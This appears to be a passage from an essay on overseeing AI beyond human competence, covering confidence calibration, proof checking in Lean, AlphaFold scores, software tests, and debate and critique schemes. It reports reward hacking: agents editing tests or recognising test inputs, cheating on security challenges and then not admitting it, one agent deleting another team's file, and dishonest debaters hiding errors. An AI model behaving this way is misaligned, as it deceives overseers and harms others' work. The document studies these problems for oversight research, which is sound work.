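Making an AI more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to obey particular rules, the forecasts broke those rules less often but did not become reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. Fluri and colleagues found something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs, but large differences between reworded versions of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

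A designer can still use the checks to flag additional cases. If related answers contradict each other, the case goes to a receiver, however confident the AI is. This catches some errors that a confidence threshold would miss.

#### Repeating the same question

The simplest consistency check is to ask the AI the same question several times, as Jain and colleagues did in their fact-checking experiment. The method cannot detect an error the AI repeats every time.

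In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted such errors in nine models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 additional attempts. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors. A detector based on disagreement between attempts had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones, which is at best little better than chance.

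A different model may reveal some of these errors. One Qwen model repeated an error on some questions, and a larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of them. Tan and colleagues improved detection by training a detector on the internal states of both the answering model and a second model. But they needed questions with known answers to train it, and people don't have those for tasks they cannot mark.

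### When wrong answers have higher confidence

Confidence can also become unreliable on the problems an AI finds hardest. In *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers to each problem in LiveCodeBench-v6, a set of programming problems with tests that show whether a solution works. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words as it wrote, so confidence was high when a few words were much more likely than the rest.

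Across all the problems, right answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had higher average confidence than wrong ones. On problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong answers had slightly higher average confidence, at 9.03 against 8.79 for right ones (the score is not a percentage). This reversal did not appear clearly in both models tested. There is stronger evidence that confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on these problems, as it was on the transcripts about deception. The AUROC was close to chance for both models, at 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.50 for a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters.

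Some wrong answers had extremely high confidence, so choosing the most confident of 64 answers was often worse than choosing one at random. On a set of competition mathematics problems, choosing the most confident answer lowered the accuracy of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 76.5% to 68.0%. It helped in some cases, raising a small DeepSeek model's accuracy on the programming problems from 47.8% to 54.9%.

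Kong and colleagues think high confidence early in an answer often means the model has settled on one approach too soon. In their example, the problem was to find the longest path through a tree on which no value repeats, and only 4 of the Qwen model's 128 answers were correct. In its most confident answer, the model wrongly assumed from the start that the search could stop whenever a value repeated. In a correct answer, it spent much longer working out where a path could begin, and its confidence was lower during that part.

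They therefore tried a score that rewards high confidence near the end of the reasoning and penalises it near the beginning. This raised the AUROC on the hard programming problems to 0.61 for Qwen and 0.62 for GPT-OSS-120B. Both are better than chance but below the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found typical for factual questions.

A confidence threshold might still flag hard problems as a group if the AI is more confident on easy ones. But if most of its work is at the limit of its ability, the threshold would pick out errors little better than chance. Kong and colleagues could identify the hard problems only because they had tests to mark the answers. Without such tests, a designer would not know which problems were hard.

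### Errors that people can recognise

A system that is better than any person can be badly wrong in situations that people understand. KataGo, a program for the board game Go, plays far better than the best professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although amateurs can beat the attacker. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and leave the ring open to capture. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

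KataGo chooses moves by estimating its chance of winning from the positions they lead to. It repeatedly chose moves that allowed the capture, so its estimates must have been badly wrong. Its own uncertainty would therefore be a poor guide to when it needed help. More computation reduced the problem, but the attacker still won 72% of the games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In one, KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. In another, the researchers trained a version through nine rounds of attack and defence. Both worked well against the attacks they were designed for, but new attackers still won many games.

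| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on examples, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, but this program also lost to attacks on ring-shaped groups. Most of the new attacks were variations on the original. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but what the programs learned from one did not carry over to the next.

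The attackers had searched for these weaknesses, so their win rates do not measure how often KataGo makes such mistakes in ordinary games. Those rates are more relevant to tasks where somebody benefits from the AI's errors, such as fraud detection.

Language models also make errors that people can easily recognise, even when no one is attacking the models. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* come in groups of four similar versions. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, the average success rate fell to 86%.

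Scores inevitably fall somewhat when a model has to be right 16 times in a row. If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, the model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, so repeating those questions would not have exposed the errors.

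Different models also tended to fail on the same version of a question. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. A second model may therefore help less here than it did on the factual questions that Tan and colleagues studied. The result also suggests that calibrating on easier tasks is risky, because even a nearly identical question can be much harder for a model.

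The models often gave wrong answers without expressing doubt. According to an AI judge, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. A second judge found somewhat lower rates. The researchers did not measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether hedging is a useful signal. But sending people only the hedged answers would have missed most of the errors. People could probably have corrected many of them, since individuals got 91% of the original questions right and the models did no better on the questions that everyone solved.

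## Sending uncertain cases to verification

Handing a flagged case to a person to answer helps only if the person would answer it better than the AI. The case can instead be sent for verification, which means testing whether the AI's answer is right by a procedure that doesn't require being able to produce that answer. A person or a simple program can therefore catch the mistakes of an AI that is far better at finding answers.

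### Why checking can be easier than finding

A small example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes the problem.

Finding three numbers that add up to zero in the list −41, −26, −17, −9, 5, 12, 20, 38 can mean trying many of the 56 possible combinations. Checking the answer −17, 5 and 12 only requires adding them up. With 1,000 numbers, there are about 166 million combinations. A clever method needs roughly a million steps to find an answer, but checking one still takes two additions.

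Only one of the two possible answers is this easy to check. If an AI reports that no three numbers in a list add up to zero, it has no example to show as proof, and the obvious way to check is to repeat the search. Claims that something is the best, or that nothing is missing, are often hard to check for the same reason. A driver can confirm that a route is under 500 miles by adding up its stages, but the sum doesn't show that no shorter route exists.

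For some problems, any answer is hard to check. In certain experiments, a quantum computer produces random samples from a probability distribution that ordinary computers cannot reproduce in a reasonable time. Aaronson points out in *Updates!* that the central problem with these experiments is that directly checking the samples on an ordinary computer takes exponential time.

A check also has to be strict enough for the problem. Suppose it passes every right answer and some of the wrong ones. If the AI is right on a share p of the cases, then

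share of passed answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × share of wrong answers that pass).

| AI right before checking | Check passes half of wrong answers | Check passes 1 in 10 | Check passes 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 99% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 91% |

A check that passes one wrong answer in ten works well when the AI is right in most cases. On problems the AI almost never solves, most answers that pass the same check are wrong, because nearly all the answers being checked are wrong.

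When an answer fails a check, the case is still unresolved, so the system has to try again or withhold its answer. If a check takes few resources, a designer can run it on every answer, whatever the AI's confidence. The check then catches confident errors that a confidence threshold would miss, and poor calibration does no harm. Confidence matters when checks take too many resources to run on every answer and the designer has to choose which answers to check.

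### What a proof checker checks

Mathematicians traditionally check proofs by reading them, and readers miss errors. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected to a journal article that claimed to settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. They argued that the article fell far short of a proof because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

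Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The user first defines the objects the theorem is about, or takes definitions from a shared library, and then states the theorem in Lean. A person or an AI writes the proof, often with programs that fill in routine steps. Lean turns the proof into a long chain of elementary inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed logical rules. Lean can also list any gaps or added assumptions. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so the kernel can check a proof that no person could have written.

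Lean cannot check whether the theorem means what people think it means. Suppose engineers want to prove that a program sorts any list of numbers. They write the theorem as "for every list, the program's output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Lean would accept the proof. The engineers forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

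People therefore still have to read the definitions and the statement, but this is usually a far smaller job than reading the proof.

Writing a proof in Lean can be much more work than writing it on paper. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a well-known proof that relies on the fact that a computer can combine some strings of bits quickly. Fortnow found this so obvious that he had left it out of an earlier account, but proving it in Lean is very complicated. AI is reducing the work involved. After Fortnow drafted the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of the result he had said lacked one.

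### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of the machine-checked results of October 2026 is about the difference between finding a solution and checking one. In the problem 3-SAT, there are n switches and a list of conditions, each involving three of the switches. Checking whether a setting of the switches meets every condition only requires going through the list. Finding such a setting by trying them all can take 2ⁿ attempts, which doubles with every extra switch. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number c above zero.

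OpenAI and Anthropic both released AI-written refutations on October 26, each with a Lean proof. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm whose running time, apart from a smaller factor, is 2 raised to the power

constant × n × (log log n) / √(log n).

As n grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero. The exponent therefore eventually falls below cn, however small c is, and this refutes the hypothesis.

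The theorem in OpenAI's Lean file differs slightly from the one in its paper. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the file has (log log n)² where the paper has log log n, so it proves a somewhat slower running time. The fraction containing the squared term also shrinks to zero, so the file still refutes ETH. But Lean cannot check whether the file and the paper make the same claim, so somebody has to compare them. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound.

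Both companies' Lean files also differ from their papers in what counts as a step. The files measure time on a theoretical machine, while the papers use a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, reported in November that he had connected the two with further machine-checked proofs. Some parts of that connection are still in prose, and AI agents wrote much of the work.

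Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with its paper, and it kept the file containing the formal statement short so that people could check it too. But a model that misread the claim when writing the formal statement may make the same mistake when comparing that statement with the paper, just as models repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question several times.

Human experts have mostly worked on understanding the proof. OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT to examine it, who brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. Novaknown reports that OpenAI's first version was unreadable and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. The three examiners plan a virtual meeting for other researchers before the end of 2026. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another simplification a month later.

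Szeider also worked out that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The algorithm therefore doesn't speed up the search on any real computer, and checking a solution to 3-SAT remains far easier than finding one.

A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) describes how Fortnow, as a graduate student, checked every step of a difficult manuscript but could not explain the idea behind the proof when his adviser asked. With a proof checker such as Lean, experts can accept a proof first and study it later. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that an AI proof extending his own earlier theorem was correct, partly because it reportedly had a Lean version, and expected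 to need time to understand it.

### The Yang–Mills existence proof

On the same day, OpenAI released another machine-checked proof, this one about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, by Jaffe and Witten, sets out the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for solving it. A full solution must show that the theory exists in four dimensions and that it has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's proof covers existence.

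A computer can check such a proof only after somebody has defined what it means for a physical theory to exist. Jaffe and Witten require a construction with certain mathematical properties that physicists expect of any quantum field theory. They also require it to be non-trivial, because a theory in which particles never affect each other could have all those properties without describing a force. Lean can confirm that a construction meets the definitions in the file, but specialists have to decide whether those definitions describe Yang–Mills theory.

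Specialists can do this, and can examine the refutation of ETH, without being able to solve either problem. If OpenAI's model had deferred the original questions to them, they probably could not have answered, since researchers had worked on both for decades.

### Measuring what AlphaFold is unsure of

When an AI's answer describes something physical, people can check uncertain cases by measurement. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. An expert's guess would usually be much worse, so it makes no sense to defer to it. But biologists can measure the shape, for instance by passing X-rays through a crystal of the protein. This can take months or years, so they have to choose which predictions to check.

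AlphaFold gives each residue (an amino acid in the protein chain) a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score predicts how closely the residue's surroundings would match a measured structure. To calculate the true score, researchers use the measured structure to find all the residues within 15 ångströms (Å) of it. One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring atoms in a protein are one or two apart. The researchers then calculate the share of the distances to these residues that AlphaFold predicted to within 0.5 Å, repeat this for 1, 2 and 4 Å, and average the four shares. If the shares are 40%, 70%, 90% and 100%, the score is 75. AlphaFold learned to predict this score from proteins with known structures, so it can estimate the score for a protein that nobody has measured.

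Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, compared predicted and true scores for 10,795 protein chains. The correlation was 0.76, and the line that best fitted the results was

true score = 0.997 × predicted score − 1.17.

A chain with a predicted score of 80 had a true score of about 79 on average, which is very good calibration. The documentation for Phenix, software for working out protein structures from measurements, gives the errors in position that correspond to the scores.

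| AlphaFold's score for a residue | Median error | Share of residues more than 2 Å out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

AlphaFold's confidence score separates good predictions from bad ones well, but a tenth of the residues in the highest confidence band are badly misplaced. An error of 2 Å matters to a chemist designing a drug to fit a small pocket in the protein, so the chemist may need a measurement even where AlphaFold is confident.

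Low scores have two common explanations. AlphaFold may have failed to predict a real structure, in which case a measurement would help. The other possibility is that this part of the protein has no fixed shape, in which case there is no single structure to find and biologists disregard the predicted positions. Scores below 50 often indicate the second. Low scores are common in human proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) found that only 58% of the residues scored above 70.

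Crystallographers often combine AlphaFold's prediction with X-ray measurements. X-ray detectors record how strongly a crystal scatters the rays but not the phase, or timing, of the waves, which is needed to reconstruct the structure. A roughly correct model of the protein can supply approximate phases. Crystallographers therefore delete the parts of the prediction with low confidence scores, use the rest to get a first map of the crystal, and build the missing parts from that map. They can also use the measured data to find errors in the parts with high scores.

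This arrangement can work even if people are no better than AlphaFold at anything AlphaFold does, but it requires a large stock of measured structures to train and test the score. Those structures come from proteins that people have been able to measure, so the score may be less reliable for proteins that are hard to measure.

### Software tests

Programmers usually check software by running it on some inputs and checking the results. Suppose an AI writes a program that calls a year a leap year whenever it is divisible by four. The program passes tests on 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2026 but is wrong about 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years. Trying to prove that the program follows the calendar's rules would expose the error, because a proof has to cover every year. Testing every input is rarely possible, since even a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs.

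Attempting a proof can reveal errors even if the proof is never finished. The blogger gasstationmanager (2025) describes how Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, found a bug in a program while trying to prove it correct in Lean.

Tests are an even weaker check if the AI can see or change them. It can write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or it can edit the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Reward hacking also undermines the earlier formula, which treats the share of wrong answers that pass as fixed, because an AI that looks for ways to pass will raise that share.

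Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how often AI agents working in teams cheat. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat they saw, fewer agents cheated, but 34% still did.

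How often agents cheat varies widely between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests, which covers 20 models on this problem. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

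| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These rates are evidence that an AI can often satisfy an incomplete check without doing the task, but they don't estimate how many wrong answers a typical set of software tests would pass. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer and other ways of crossing boundaries. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a file another team was still using. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the tracker can distinguish the best models from the worst, but not the best models from one another.

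Even a test that accepts only correct answers can fail to check how the AI got them. The UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability by having models find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. A model that gets the right flag by a forbidden route passes without showing the ability the test is meant to measure. Most of the models also did not admit cheating when asked.

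Designers can hide some of the tests, but that may not be enough. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model acting as judge was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating on programming problems, and that hidden tests added little. Efroni warns that both human and AI judges can be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This measures an agent's willingness to cheat, but it can't find other loopholes.

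### Costly, slow and missing checks

A check is worth running only if it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. If 40% of flagged answers are wrong and each error costs $50, even a perfect check is worth at most $20 per flagged answer. Formal proof has often been too expensive to justify. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, did what its specification required. The proof took about 20 person-years, including tool development. That much work may be worthwhile for aircraft software but not for a shopping app. AI that writes proofs cheaply makes formal proof worthwhile for more software, although people still have to decide what the program should do.

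Other checks take too long. A doctor may need to know today whether a treatment will keep a patient alive for ten years. Researchers often use a quicker measure to predict the outcome, but the prediction can be wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. The drugs increased deaths. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. An AI that searches through thousands of treatments for the best result on a quick measure could make this mistake more often, because it will find more treatments that improve the measure without improving the outcome.

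For questions of strategy, waiting for the outcome may not show whether an AI's advice was good. A company that follows advice to enter a new market will see how that decision turns out, but not what would have happened if it had stayed out. A good decision can also turn out badly through bad luck, and the company can't repeat the decision many times to see how it usually turns out.

Ethical questions may have no agreed test for a right answer, even in principle. Two doctors can agree on every fact about two patients and still disagree about which of them should get the last bed in intensive care. They can check the AI's recommendation for factual errors and contradictions, and have other AI systems look for flaws in its argument, as in debate. But a recommendation can pass all these checks and still rest on a principle that one of the doctors rejects. Without a shared standard, neither doctor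 can say how accurate the AI is or whether a person would do better.

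## Giving people a smaller question through decomposition, critique and debate

Many questions beyond human competence have no proof checker, laboratory measurement or reliable test. Researchers who want a human verdict anyway try to give the person less to judge. Someone who can't answer the whole question may be able to answer part of it, decide whether a stated flaw is real, or settle one disputed step.

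*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI reviews it and claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second disputes the step that calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the working system has a different version of the library. A person can check the version without having read the change.

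The AI still defers to a person, but the benefit of deferring now depends on how well people answer the smaller question and on whether that answer settles the larger one.

### Splitting the question

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, a way of training an AI on questions that no person can answer or mark alone. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A city could find out which is better by building one and waiting ten years, but that is too slow for training. Instead:

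1. A person splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design serves passengers better, which costs less and what could go wrong with each.
2. Copies of the AI answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines the answers into a verdict, which involves value judgements such as how to weigh present costs against later ones.
4. The AI trains on the original question and the verdict, until it can give such verdicts by itself.
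5. The person repeats the process with copies of the improved AI, which can answer harder questions.

At first the AI's answers are useless, so it learns to answer only the questions the person can answer unaided. The person can then use those answers to work out slightly harder questions, which the AI also learns to answer. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, which saves most of the person's time. If all goes well, the AI eventually answers roughly as a huge team of people would, with each member handling a small piece. The teamwork can be inefficient, because the AI still has something to learn from even if ten copies and a person do only slightly better than one copy.

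Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems. In one, a table gives each of 64 items a successor, and the AI has to find the item it would reach by following the table for a given number of steps. To find the item 40 steps away, it can find the one 20 steps away and then go 20 steps further. The AI learned almost as quickly from such splits as from correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of splitting, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of solved problems. But a short program did the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real questions.

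Errors also accumulate. If a conclusion depends on n steps, and a judge has a chance p of being right about each one, independently of the others, the chance of being right about all of them is pⁿ.

| Accuracy on each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

If a person judges each of 20 steps with 98% accuracy and the errors are independent, they get every step right about 67% of the time. That is no better than judging the whole question directly with 70% accuracy. Splitting a question therefore helps only if the pieces are much easier to judge than the whole, or if the conclusion can still hold despite a few mistakes, as it can when several separate lines of evidence support it.

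Some questions may be impossible to split into smaller ones. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano argue that experts can often be 90% sure of an answer but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert may rely on concepts and instincts that come from seeing many cases. For example, a nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse from a combination of signs that wouldn't be alarming on their own. An AI that has learned from millions of cases may know many things this way.

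Christiano and colleagues accept that solving pieces separately can be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole. They are optimistic mainly because human organisations divide up work and often achieve far more than individuals. They also point out that the trained AI doesn't have to copy the splitting and can reach the verdict its own way. This only partly answers the objection, because somebody still has to split the question during training. A bad split can also produce subquestions that no longer address the original question, as when subtask delegation turned transcripts about deception into questions about gardening.

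### Judging a criticism of the answer

Finding the mistake in a long proof is hard, but if a reviewer claims that a particular step is wrong, a reader can concentrate on that step. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose critiquing the critiques in turn. They suppose that judging a critique is easier than writing one, judging a critique of critiques is easier still, and so on.

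They first tested this on 32 Chinese graduates, most of them professional data annotators, using five kinds of multiple-choice questions, 64 of each. Some participants answered the questions. Others compared two answers and their reasoning, then gave their own answer, which counted as a critique. Others compared two critiques and then gave their own answer.

A critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about five times as much effort as one answer. The table therefore includes majority votes that took the same total effort.

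| Kind of question | One answer | Vote among answers | One critique | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% | 56% | 58% | 61% | 61% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 82% | 83% | 87% | 91% |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 80% | 79% | 84% | 84% |
| Figure puzzles | 65% | 78% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| Civil service exam | 70% | 84% | 84% | 85% | 86% |

Accuracy rose at each level, but much of the rise came from having more people work on each question. Critiques of critiques were on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a vote among plain answers, but only 1.6 points more accurate than a vote among critiques. With 64 questions of each kind, 1.6 points is one question, so the evidence that a second level of critique improves accuracy is weak.

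The same people then judged the work of two Qwen models that were better than they were at difficult mathematics and English questions.

| Task and model | People alone | AI alone | People comparing AI answers | People comparing AI critiques | People comparing AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 44% | 46% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 44% | 63% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
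| English, 7 billion | 34% | 52% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, 72 billion | 34% | 66% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

People who would have done worse than the AI by answering on their own did better than it when they compared two of its answers. Scalable oversight depends on people being able to do this, but there were so few questions that some of the differences may be due to chance. There was less support for the idea that each level is easier than the one below, since moving from critiques to critiques of critiques lowered people's accuracy in three of the four rows.

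Wen and colleagues also left out the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. The ones it always got wrong matter most for oversight, because none of the answers the person compares is right. When AI models did the critiquing, a Qwen model given two wrong answers found the right one 1.1% of the time, and a Gemma model 13.6%. At the third level, the rates were 1.3% and 2.7%. Critiques seem to help mainly in choosing between answers already proposed.

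Each move up also assumes that the level below has reported what matters. Wen and colleagues compare the method to a manager evaluating subordinates' assessments instead of going through the details. If two subordinates both overlook or conceal the same problem, the manager may have no reason to suspect that it exists. The Qwen models had no incentive to mislead anyone.

### Making two AI systems argue

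Debate gives a critic an incentive to expose flaws. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the original version:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and both train to win.

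In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where a person should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person now has to judge only one small point about passports. A full comparison would cover many other things, such as the weather, the beaches and the cost, but the debate follows a single line of argument. If both systems choose their strongest points, the result of that line is evidence about the arguments they left out. Once the systems are trained, people can ask for an answer without running a debate.

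Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Counting prime numbers is one such case. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She has to state how many are in each half of the range, and if her two figures add up to her total, at least one must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong one, and Alice has to divide that half again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power can settle far harder problems this way than by checking an answer directly.

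"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment without people. An image classifier given six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a lying program took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false answer in advance, the classifier picked the honest program's answer 88.9% of the time.

### When neither side can find the flaw

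In the prime-counting example, Bob can count the primes in each half, so he always knows where the error is. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions, and found that a dishonest debater can often avoid being caught this way. The debater builds a long argument that contains a fatal error, but neither side knows where it is. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

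In a debate, a false claim can be hard to refute even when both debaters know it is false. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number has factors without finding them. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Both she and her opponent, Bob, know that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, which is much harder than testing whether it is prime. If he picks a range at random, it probably contains no factor, and Alice's claim about it is true.

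A judge has trouble distinguishing a long argument with a hidden error from a long, correct one. In both cases, nearly every step that anyone examines is right, and one debater insists that there is an error somewhere. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking ten random steps finds it only 1% of the time. Barnes and Christiano could construct such flawed arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They believe the problem may also limit iterated amplification, because it too relies on arguments too large for anyone to check in full.

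Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with prover-estimator debate, which changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. Alice earns a reward at each stage only if she correctly identifies the direction of an error in Bob's probabilities.

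Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is probably only 10 points too low and she gains little. If she hides the error in the same way again, his next estimate is off by at most about one point. Instead of Bob having to find the flaw in Alice's argument, Alice has to find a flaw in his probabilities, which she can't do without knowing where her own error is.

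The price is that Alice may also lose with a true argument. Bob can express a little doubt about each of her claims, and if all of them are necessary, the doubts add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable, which means that

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × chance that any one smaller claim is wrong,

where ρ is a fairly small number. They give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the published studies. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 20 steps that are all necessary, ρ is 20, and a 2% doubt about each step can mean a 40% doubt about the conclusion. The payoff that the theory guarantees to an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, this is 1/256 for the drug and 1/160,000 if every level is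 a 20-step chain, so training would have very little to reward in the second case.

Stability matters only for getting true arguments accepted. Bob can beat a false argument on average even if it is unstable, using about as much computation as Alice. The method therefore errs on the side of rejecting answers. An earlier version of the main theorem contained a mistake in the definition of stability, which three of the researchers corrected. The proof assumes that the final human judgement is correct, and experiments are needed to show how far that assumption holds.

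### Debates with human judges

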